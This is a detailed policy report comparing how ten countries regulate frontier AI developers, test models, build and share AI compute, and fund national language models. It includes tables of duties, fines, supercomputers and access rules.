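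The institute also publishes Inspect, a software platform that companies, universities and other governments can use to run their own tests. Clingendael suggests that the government renamed the institute in February 2025 partly to avoid friction with Washington, by showing that the institute would not rule on issues such as free speech. The institute has reason to avoid such friction because it relies on American companies for access to their models.

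The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, if it cannot tell from documents whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. This power to investigate does not mean that officials see every model before release. Staffing may be a problem. The July amendment calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical experts, and Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. France has its own evaluation institute, INESIA, which was set up in 2025 and coordinates existing public bodies.

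The other four institutes started on a smaller scale:

- **Japan** opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a government IT agency. It mainly publishes guides to evaluation and adversarial testing. It had only a few dozen staff at first, though the government has said it wants to expand it greatly.
- **South Korea** opened its institute in November 2024 within a state electronics laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. The AI Basic Act gives it a basis in law but does not oblige developers to hand over models before release.
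- **Canada** launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. Much of the money goes to outside researchers.
- **Singapore** gave the role in 2024 to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had started in 2022 with S$50 million. It concentrates on testing methods and has no power over developers.

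These institutes belong to an international network that includes the EU and the United States and has run joint tests to compare methods. Sharing methods lets a small institute do more with its money, but each institute still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### One model released in four jurisdictions

Suppose an American company has trained a new frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to offer it through a chatbot and an API in the EU, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom. The company has no office in any of them. Its duties would be as follows.

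**European Union.** The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which could be well before training ends. It appoints a representative in the EU, prepares the technical documentation and publishes a summary of the training data. It tests the model, reduces the systemic risks it finds and secures the weights. If it has signed the code of practice, it also sends the AI Office a safety report on the model around the time of release. It does not need the Commission's permission to release the model, but it must report serious incidents afterwards.

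**South Korea.** The model passes 10²⁶ operations, so the company checks whether the model also meets the decree's other conditions. If it does, the company carries out the risk assessment, sets up the incident system and reports to the minister. The company also tells users that the chatbot is generative AI, labels its output and appoints a Korean representative if the company is large enough, as a frontier developer almost certainly would be.

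**Japan.** The company has no testing or notification duties under the AI Promotion Act. It should cooperate if officials ask for information, and it must obey ordinary laws, such as those on privacy. It can invite the Japanese institute to test the model.

In the United Kingdom, no AI statute requires a developer to notify anyone about its model or test it. The developer can choose to give the AI Security Institute early access to the model, as several large developers have done. Data protection and online safety law still apply to the service.

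If the company applied its European safety measures everywhere, Japanese and British users would benefit too. But they would have no guarantee of this, because the company could release the model in Britain first and finish its European paperwork later. If the company had given the institute early access, British officials might also know more about the model than European officials on the day of release.

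### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers agree to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models under their control.

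The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of the ten countries compared here had signed by then. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

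The British signature is a change of course, since Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain now also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

The Call goes further than the clearest part of EU law in one respect, because its promise of shutdown mechanisms explicitly covers training and internal use, where the AI Act's reach is disputed. But the Call has no deadlines, penalties or shared limit on acceptable risk. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they would presumably judge that themselves. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. France has such standards, but the United Kingdom and Canada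 have little for a frontier developer to comply with.

### Whether small markets can influence developers

The case against national rules is that a small country needs frontier developers more than they need it. If a rule requires changing the model itself, the change costs about the same whether the rule covers Denmark's six million people or the EU's 450 million. A developer might accept that cost to keep the European market, but would have much less reason to accept it for Denmark alone. It could delay the release there, offer a weaker model or leave. The government would then have to choose between dropping the rule and depriving its own companies of the best models.

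This argument is strong against a small country acting alone with rules that are expensive to follow, but weaker when compliance costs little. Few developers would leave South Korea to avoid writing a risk report and hiring a representative, and compliance would cost even less if several countries accepted the same report. Countries can also use existing laws. Chatham House notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was facing bans from German app stores over data protection. Such a ban can hurt a consumer service, but it doesn't affect open weights that people have already downloaded.

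Testing expertise gives a government a different kind of influence, because developers want its help. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. No law required OpenAI to fix them. The example is encouraging, but it comes from the developer's own account, and developers give up much less by fixing a safeguard than by delaying a release. There is little public evidence that a voluntary test has ever stopped a developer from releasing a model it was determined to release.

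For most of the ten countries, joining a larger market or building real testing expertise therefore looks more promising than writing a strict national law. The EU has the market and the legal powers, but it has not yet shown that it can use them against a frontier developer. The British institute has found problems in the models it tested, but it has no legal power to make developers keep giving it access.

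### The ten countries side by side

The fines in the table are the maximum for breaking rules specific to AI models. Other laws, such as those on data protection, carry their own penalties. The last column covers signatures up to 10 November 2026.

| Country | AI-specific duties for frontier developers | Maximum fine | Main testing body | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None in statute | None | AI Security Institute, with voluntary access before release | Yes |
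| France | EU AI Act, extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU AI Office, with legal powers; INESIA at national level | Yes |
| Canada | None in statute; voluntary code | None | Canadian AI Safety Institute, no power to demand access | Yes |
| Japan | General duty to cooperate with the government | None | Japan AI Safety Institute, no power to demand access | Yes |
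| South Korea | AI Basic Act, extra duties above 10²⁶ operations if other conditions are met | 30 million won | Korean AI Safety Institute, no power to demand access | No |
| Singapore | None in statute; detailed guidance | None | Digital Trust Centre, no power to demand access | No |
| Netherlands | Same as France | Same as France | EU AI Office | Yes |
| Denmark | Same as France | Same as France | EU AI Office | No |
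| Switzerland | None in statute; sector-by-sector changes planned | None | Not a founding member of the testing network | No |
| United Arab Emirates | None in statute; non-binding charter | None | Not a founding member of the testing network | No |

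## Who hosts, owns and can use AI computing power

A national policy also matters if it changes how much compute people in the country can obtain. A data centre outside Paris may belong to an American company and run on American chips, and a nearby university may be unable to use it. Governments still tend to call compute "sovereign" when it is located in their country.

### Location, ownership and chip supply

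*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of compute sovereignty: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country can host a lot of compute even if foreign companies own the data centres and supply the chips.

The researchers, who work mainly at the University of Oxford, measured all three with a census of the public cloud, meaning computing that anyone can rent on demand. They covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market: three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Each provider divides its network into cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres in one area. Customers must choose a region before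 renting a chip, so the providers' websites show which chips are available in each region.

The latest results, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, cover 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, offer AI chips. Customers can rent chips suitable for training in 24 of those countries, and only chips suitable for inference in the other nine. The United States has 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

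Ownership is much more concentrated than location. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Foreign companies own at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions, even if all six European-owned ones are there. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the same research, reports that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips, and puts the American share above 95%.

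*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) gives figures for individual countries from an earlier round of the census, in October 2023. Singapore had five cloud regions with AI chips, and Japan and South Korea had four each. The United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands had two each, and France and Switzerland had one each. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with AI chips, and Denmark had no cloud regions. Outside the United States, only the Netherlands offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training.

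The researchers found training chips in 17 countries and territories in that round and 24 in the later one. Some of the increase is probably real, but the later round also covered nine providers instead of six.

### What a count of cloud regions misses

In a count of cloud regions, a region with fifty chips carries the same weight as one with fifty thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, including three from the big cloud companies, how many chips each region had. None could or would give a number, but they generally agreed that American regions had more of any given type of chip than regions elsewhere.

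The OECD has since automated the count, but with the same weakness. In OECD's *AI compute*, each location gets the grade of its best chip. A site that rents out Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, gets the same top grade as one full of the far faster B300.

The census also leaves out smaller cloud companies, private clusters and government supercomputers, so it can greatly understate the computing power in a small country. Switzerland appeared in the 2023 round with one region of old chips, yet within a year its national supercomputing centre had opened one of the largest public AI machines in the world. Denmark did not appear in that round, but a year later it had a machine with more than 1,500 H100s.

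Still, OECD's *The geography of AI compute* makes a fair case for counting the public cloud first, because small firms and universities can rent it and providers publish what they offer. Most private clusters serve only their owners. This suggests asking who may use the machines and at what price, in addition to where they are, who owns them and who supplies the chips.

### Britain's public compute

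The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource is the easiest national programme to check, because a minister has told Parliament how many chips it has. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from April, lists about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn in Cambridge. Neither number had changed since the resource opened in July 2025. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030 and to spend up to £2 billion on public compute.

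Some of that expansion has begun. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* now lists a second machine, Zenith, built with AMD, Dell and Intel. Computer Weekly gives its budget as £36 million. The larger project, a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, is still out to tender. EPCC (2026), the centre that will run it, expects to open it in the first quarter of 2028.

Users pay nothing, but they have to apply, and *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires projects to take place in the country and aim to benefit it. Small companies can get up to 20,000 chip-hours for early product development, according to the OECD. That is enough to run about nine chips continuously for three months. A call for larger research projects, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI (ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*).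 The maximum is equivalent to running 160 chips, or 3% of the machine, for a year.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a favourable official evaluation of the resource's first phase. The evaluation found that 43 universities had run 414 projects and that there was enough capacity for everyone who qualified. But demand is starting to strain capacity as the government also gives computing time to start-ups backed by its Sovereign AI fund. Isambard-AI has fallen from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings within a year.

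Salmon also reports a second official study, which estimates that British users need 33–40 billion chip-hours a year (measured in H100s) and that national programmes meet around 15% of British demand. The 15% cannot be a share of those chip-hours. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion, which would take some 565,000 chips running nonstop. Isambard-AI and Dawn together have 6,472, enough for 57 million chip-hours a year, or less than 0.2% of the estimated demand. The 15% probably reflects how survey respondents said they got their compute, and the study warns that users of national facilities were more likely to respond.

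### How the other programmes share out compute

Switzerland has the largest single public machine among the ten countries. Alps, in Lugano, has 10,752 of the same Nvidia chips as Isambard-AI. ETH Zurich runs it through the national supercomputing centre, and researchers can use it free if they pass peer review. A national initiative that trains open language models received more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps in its first phase, over a tenth of the machine's annual capacity.

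A company called the Danish Centre for AI Innovation owns Gefion, Denmark's national AI supercomputer, which has 1,528 H100s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charitable foundation funded by the drug maker's profits, put up most of the money, and the state holds about 15% through an investment fund. NVIDIA's *Denmark Launches Leading Sovereign AI Supercomputer to Solve Scientific Challenges* describes the machine as serving industry, start-ups and academia, but the company sells time on it, so access depends more on users having a budget or a grant than on their sector.

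France, the Netherlands and Denmark can also use the EU's AI factories, a network of public supercomputers with staff who advise users. Start-ups and small firms can use them free for innovation projects. They get quick decisions on small requests but must compete for large ones. This access matters most to the Netherlands, whose own research supercomputer has only a few hundred recent AI chips and whose AI factory, in Groningen, is still being set up. France's own research supercomputer, Jean Zay, near Paris, has 1,456 H100 chips as well as older ones. The European Commission also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, but none is running yet.

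Japan spends much of its money on subsidies to companies. The economy ministry has helped firms such as Sakura Internet and SoftBank build AI clouds in the country, which sell computing time to customers. It also funds ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, whose users also pay for time. South Korea's government buys chips itself. In 2025 it spent about 1.5 trillion won on some 13,000 chips and placed them with Korean cloud companies. Universities are offered free time on them, while firms pay a small fraction of the market price. Nvidia has also promised South Korea 260,000 chips over several years, mostly for private companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

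Canada and Singapore both build compute and help users pay for it. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024 divides C$2 billion into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million for private data centres and C$300 million for small firms' cloud bills. The cloud fund covers about two-thirds of a firm's bill if the cloud is in Canada and half if it is abroad, so firms have a reason to buy locally but need not wait for a new Canadian machine. Singapore's public AI machine is small, with 320 H100s. The government has also set aside S$150 million to help companies use AI through the big cloud providers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the providers with data centres in Singapore.

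The Emirates' programme is the largest planned and the least public. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is developing with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts are expected to start in 2026, according to Perera's *The Sovereign AI Stack*. G42 builds the site, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, so Emirati researchers have no obvious right to use its chips. The plan is also part of a wider set of deals in which countries host data centres and get better access to American models.

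Spending figures are much less reliable than chip counts. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects compiled by the American think tank CNAS, finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment. But its totals mix announcements, signed contracts and money already spent. It lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud with just over 4,000 Nvidia chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, about $885,000 a chip. The first phase of Britain's AI Research Resource cost about £46,000 a chip, based on the £300 million given in *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The Abu Dhabi figure matches the 13 billion dirhams the emirate announced for its entire digital government strategy, so most of it presumably pays for other things.

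### Two national programmes beside a commercial cluster

A convenient unit for adding up chips of different makes is the H100-equivalent, based on speed at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training. An H100 can do about 989 trillion such operations a second. The Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI and Alps are of the same generation as the H100, so each counts as one. Dawn's Intel chips can do about 839 trillion, so each counts as 839 ÷ 989, or 0.85.

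- United Kingdom: 5,448 + (1,024 × 0.85) = about 6,300
- Switzerland: 10,752

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted 200,000 chips in March 2025 at Colossus, the Memphis cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its own models. The chips were H100s and H200s, which run at the same speed, so Colossus was about 32 times the size of the British programme and 19 times the size of the Swiss one. If Zenith's £36 million bought the British programme another 1,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Colossus would still be 23 times its size. Companies have since built clusters larger than Colossus.

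Switzerland's lead over Britain in public compute is wider relative to population. Switzerland has nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per million people, while Britain has about 90.

The next table converts the gap into training time. It shows how long each machine, working on nothing else, would need to train a model using 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and one using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times South Korea's threshold. Chips reach perhaps 40% of their top speed during training, so Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would together deliver about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

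| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 54 days | 4.4 years |
| Alps | 10,752 | 27 days | 2.2 years |
| Colossus (March 2025) | 200,000 | 1.5 days | 44 days |

Either public machine could therefore train a model large enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules, but a frontier model would be obsolete before training finished. No research team gets a whole machine for two months, either. The largest award in the 2026 Isambard-AI call, 1.4 million chip-hours, provides about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. That is plenty for adapting an existing model, testing one for dangerous abilities or training a specialised scientific one, which is what most public users want to do.

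### American chip export rules

Almost all these machines depend on American chips, so governments also have to plan around US export rules. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to several dozen countries, including the Emirates. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted all countries into three groups.

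Seven of the ten countries compared here were among 18 close US partners that could buy AI chips almost freely. Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates were in the middle group, whose members could each import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 unless Washington approved more. China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing.

The cap would not have affected the Swiss research programme, since Alps would use only about a fifth of it. But it would have ruled out Stargate UAE as planned. The project's first 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips, assuming around two kilowatts per chip including cooling, and every chip would be faster than an H100.

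The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and announced an AI partnership with the Emirates the same week. In November it approved chip sales to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Negotiation had replaced a rule with published limits, which suited the Emirates because it had money and energy and was willing to limit its dealings with China.

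No worldwide replacement for the framework seems to have taken effect, so the 2023 licensing rules are probably still the baseline. Under those rules, an Emirati buyer needs a licence, but a Swiss, Danish or Japanese buyer normally doesn't unless its parent company is based in China or another embargoed country. The rules could change quickly. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Washington was considering new rules, which might include a requirement for foreign investment. It also notes that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of the controls on Nvidia's chips.

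This uncertainty has become an argument for buying early and keeping machines at home, even among close allies. *AI sovereignty movement gains traction as more national supercomputers emerge* describes unease in Denmark, which was in the most favoured group of 2025 but has since faced American ambitions to acquire Greenland.

### Legal reach over foreign-owned data centres

A government can claim authority over a data centre because the centre is on its territory or because one of its companies operates it. Both claims are valid in international law, and they can conflict. The best-known American example of the second kind of claim is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data they control when they receive a valid order, wherever they store it. According to ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath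 in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to withhold data stored in France from the American authorities. The company added that no such case had yet arisen.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how often this overlap occurs, using public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing capacity. For projects described as being for AI, the figures were 27% and 56%.

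These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. If the unidentified operators resemble the identified ones, the American share is 75% (48 ÷ 64) and the domestic share is only about 17%. The data end in late 2024, before most of the recent government-backed projects.

The EU is trying to reduce this exposure through its own purchasing. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location for more sensitive work (Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*). The most sensitive tiers would in effect exclude non-EU providers. The Commission has already started buying this way. In April 2026 it awarded a €180 million contract for sovereign cloud services to four European-led groups, including OVHcloud and STACKIT, according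 to Perera.

The Act would apply in France, the Netherlands and Denmark, but they start from different positions. France has large cloud companies of its own that could take over sensitive work. Denmark and the Netherlands would more often have to move from an American provider to a French or German one, so European law would cover their data but the provider would still be foreign.

Rules that limit a ministry to European providers may also force it to wait longer for new chips or pay more for them. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, and no European company operates on the same scale.

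### Sovereignty as a commercial product

American companies have responded by selling products meant to give governments sovereignty over AI. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer governments. Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres that it has helped set up in 25 countries, often run by the national telephone company. Sales of this kind reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

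The cloud companies' products differ in how much control the American supplier keeps:

- **The supplier runs everything, with extra safeguards.** Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud. The data is then unreadable to Microsoft, but the company can still receive an order to suspend the service.
- **A local company runs the supplier's technology.** In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's software, and Bleu does the same with Microsoft's. American authorities have much less legal hold over a French operator, though it still needs software updates from its American partner.
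- **The system is cut off from the supplier's network.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy these, and local staff with security clearance run them. They offer the best protection against a sudden shutdown, but outsiders can rarely check how complete the separation is.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two, because staff living in the EU run it separately from the rest of Amazon's network but Amazon still owns it.

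Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products give customers real control over data and operations, but often change the form of their dependence on American companies rather than ending it. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's platform would have to rewrite a lot of software to switch to AMD. Buying from smaller national suppliers mostly leaves a country indirectly dependent too, since those suppliers buy Nvidia chips or adapt American models. Stanford's institute discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google. Any influence from these ties would presumably have favored the products, so the study's critical findings deserve some weight.

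### Whether a local data centre gives a government control

Supporters of building data centres at home argue that a government can inspect, tax, regulate and, in an emergency, take over whatever is on its territory. Critics reply that the chips, the software and often the owner are still foreign. CNAS finds Nvidia chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks, and concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

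Some forms of dependence cause trouble much faster than others. If Denmark fell out with Washington, for example, Gefion and an American company's cloud region near Copenhagen could be disrupted at very different speeds.

If the United States stops selling chips to Denmark, both sites will keep working, but failed parts will become harder to replace, and within about five years the sites will be well behind. Danish ownership doesn't change this, because nobody in Europe makes a comparable chip.

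If the US government orders American companies to stop serving Danish customers, the cloud region could shut down the same day. The company controls the accounts and management software from abroad, so Danish police could seize the building but probably couldn't run the computers inside. Gefion's staff work for a Danish company and could keep operating it, using open-weight models they had already downloaded. This assumes that nobody can disable the chips remotely. Nvidia says they contain no kill switch, but members of Congress have proposed making exported chips report their location. A requirement to build in remote controls would considerably weaken the case for local ownership.

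Local ownership and local staff therefore give a state time to adapt, perhaps several years. That time is valuable because the suspension of some American models in June 2026 took effect within days. A foreign-owned data centre brings faster connections, construction jobs and some regulatory leverage, but very little protection against its owner's government. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which means identifying the most important dependencies and spreading them over several suppliers. For compute, the obvious first dependency to examine is who holds the passwords.

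A government also needs the right to use its machines in an emergency. The British access routes are for research and product development, and Gefion's computing time is allocated to its customers. Unless the rules give a health service or a ministry priority over other users, a national supercomputer could be fully booked when the government needs it, even if it is in the right country and has the right owner.

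### Compute in the ten countries

The second column gives the number of public cloud regions with AI chips in October 2023, the last round with figures for each country. The chips in the third column are from different generations, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

| Country | Cloud regions with AI chips | Main public or state-backed AI compute | Owner or operator | Who can use it, and at what price |
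|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6,472 chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn, plus Zenith | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | Researchers, public bodies and small firms, free on application |
| France | 1 | Jean Zay, 1,456 H100s plus older chips | French public research bodies | Researchers free; small firms through EU AI factories |
| Canada | 2 | Several university clusters; larger public machine planned | Universities | Researchers free; subsidy for small firms' cloud bills |
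| Japan | 4 | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 H200s; subsidised private clouds | State research institute; Japanese companies | Researchers and companies, for a fee |
| South Korea | 4 | About 13,000 chips bought in 2025 | State-funded, hosted by Korean cloud companies | Universities free; firms at a small fraction of the market price |
| Singapore | 5 | 320 H100s | National supercomputing centre | Researchers; subsidised commercial cloud for companies |
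| Netherlands | 2 | A few hundred recent chips; AI factory planned | Research cooperative SURF | Researchers; small firms through EU AI factories |
| Denmark | 0 | Gefion, 1,528 H100s | Danish company, with the state as minority investor | Paying companies and researchers; EU AI factories |
| Switzerland | 1 | Alps, 10,752 chips | ETH Zurich | Researchers, free after peer review |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | Over 4,000 chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud; Stargate UAE planned | Oracle with G42; OpenAI and Oracle to operate Stargate UAE | Government and regulated industries; no published route for researchers |

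## National and jointly built language models

A government that controls a data centre still needs a model to run in it. Many governments now fund what they call a "national" language model, but the computing costs of these projects range from tens of thousands of dollars to billions.

### Four kinds of national model

The most expensive national and jointly built models are those meant to compete at the frontier. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. The developer controls the finished weights and can keep using them if foreign suppliers withdraw. But it still needs foreign chips to train a successor, which it will need soon because better models appear every few months.

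Other developers train a model from scratch for a national language or for public services, without trying to match the best models. They choose the training data themselves, so they can show where it came from. Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100-class chips running at 40% of their top speed, that takes 4.4 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at $2.50 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations needs nearly 50 times as many.

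Downloading a foreign open-weight model and continuing to train it on local text costs far less. Singapore's national programme did this with a 32-billion-parameter Chinese model and roughly 100 billion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 2 × 10²² operations, or about $34,000 of computing time. The government can keep its copy permanently, but it usually can't inspect the original training data, and it depends on the foreign developer to release a better model later.

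A government can also have a foreign company run a closed model in a domestic data centre. The government then pays to use a model instead of training one, may get frontier quality, and keeps its data in the country. Its control over the model is mostly contractual, because the developer keeps the weights and controls updates.

### Mistral and Cohere

France has a private company, Mistral, rather than a state-run model project. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and says it serves over 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC. Its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, makes it fairly clear that it wants to catch up with the leaders. But €3 billion is only about 1% of the $300 billion that American technology giants announced for AI in 2025.

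Much of Mistral's funding also comes from outside France. Samsung led the round, and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Existing investors include the French state bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and several American venture capital firms. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run and modify it. The licence may matter more to a French ministry than who the shareholders are, because a ministry with a copy of the model could keep using it even if a foreign company bought Mistral.

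In October 2026 the Canadian government announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) puts the whole funding round at C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The government's share would be about 4%, which would give it some influence but not control.

According to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026), Cohere has 300 customers, many in heavily regulated industries, and plans to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. That is less than C$1 billion a year. Cohere's Command A, a 2025 model with 111 billion parameters, can run on two chips, which suits a bank that wants to keep its data in-house. Anyone can download the weights for research, but commercial users need a licence.

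### South Korea's competition

South Korea is choosing its national models by elimination. The science ministry began with five teams in 2025. Its target was about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and added a start-up, Motif Technologies. In August it dropped Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

Motif had the best model by the most widely used measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding into a single score out of 100. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's model 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31.

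The top scorer on the index could lose because the ministry's marking scheme gave the index only 25 points out of 100, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. Tests by a Korean agency were worth 15 points, expert reviews 35 and user reviews 25. Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points, as one would expect if the ministry divided index scores by four. The gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points in the expert reviews and five in the user reviews, enough to erase that lead.

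Motif asked for its detailed marks and asked whether users could tell whose model they were testing. The ministry replied that the project also rewards practical use. Dropping Motif makes sense if the goal is a model that Korean companies will adopt, but less sense if the goal is to catch up with the frontier.

By October the government had decided it needed a separate project for that. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won, possibly through a single company that would bring together the country's best developers. Private investors must match the money. The plan sets aside 800 billion won for training data and 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is 390 million won (about $290,000) per chip, so the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and running costs.

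If each of these chips does the work of four H100s, the cluster will be a fifth the size of xAI's Colossus in March 2025. The cluster would need about seven months to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The government says it wants to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is a more modest target than the word "frontier" suggests.

The original competition continues, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. Each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 chips for six months, worth 40 billion won, or $30 million. The ministry now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone will want the finalists' models if the frontier project succeeds. The government is also creating demand itself, by picking groups led by SK Telecom,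 KT and Kakao to offer all Koreans a free AI service by the end of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*).

### Models for local languages and public services

ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. It was not meant to beat the best American models. Its developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, all under open licences, so researchers can study how the model came to behave as it does. This is impossible with most open-weight models. The training data includes text from more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and excludes websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers.

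The Netherlands' GPT-NL is a smaller project with a similar purpose. Two research organisations and the national forensic institute built it with €13.5 million of public money. Dutch news publishers supplied articles in return for a share of the licence income, so professional users have to pay. The model came out in February 2026. Clingendael reports that government agencies were testing it in the spring, with a wider release planned for the second half of the year.

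Singapore also began by training models from scratch but later switched to building on foreign ones. Its S$70 million language-model programme, announced in 2023, supports SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The first versions had at most seven billion parameters. The developers have since built new versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, changing the base when a better one appeared. The programme now depends on foreign developers for its base models, but not on any single developer. The Indonesian company GoTo has used SEA-LION for its own Indonesian-language model.

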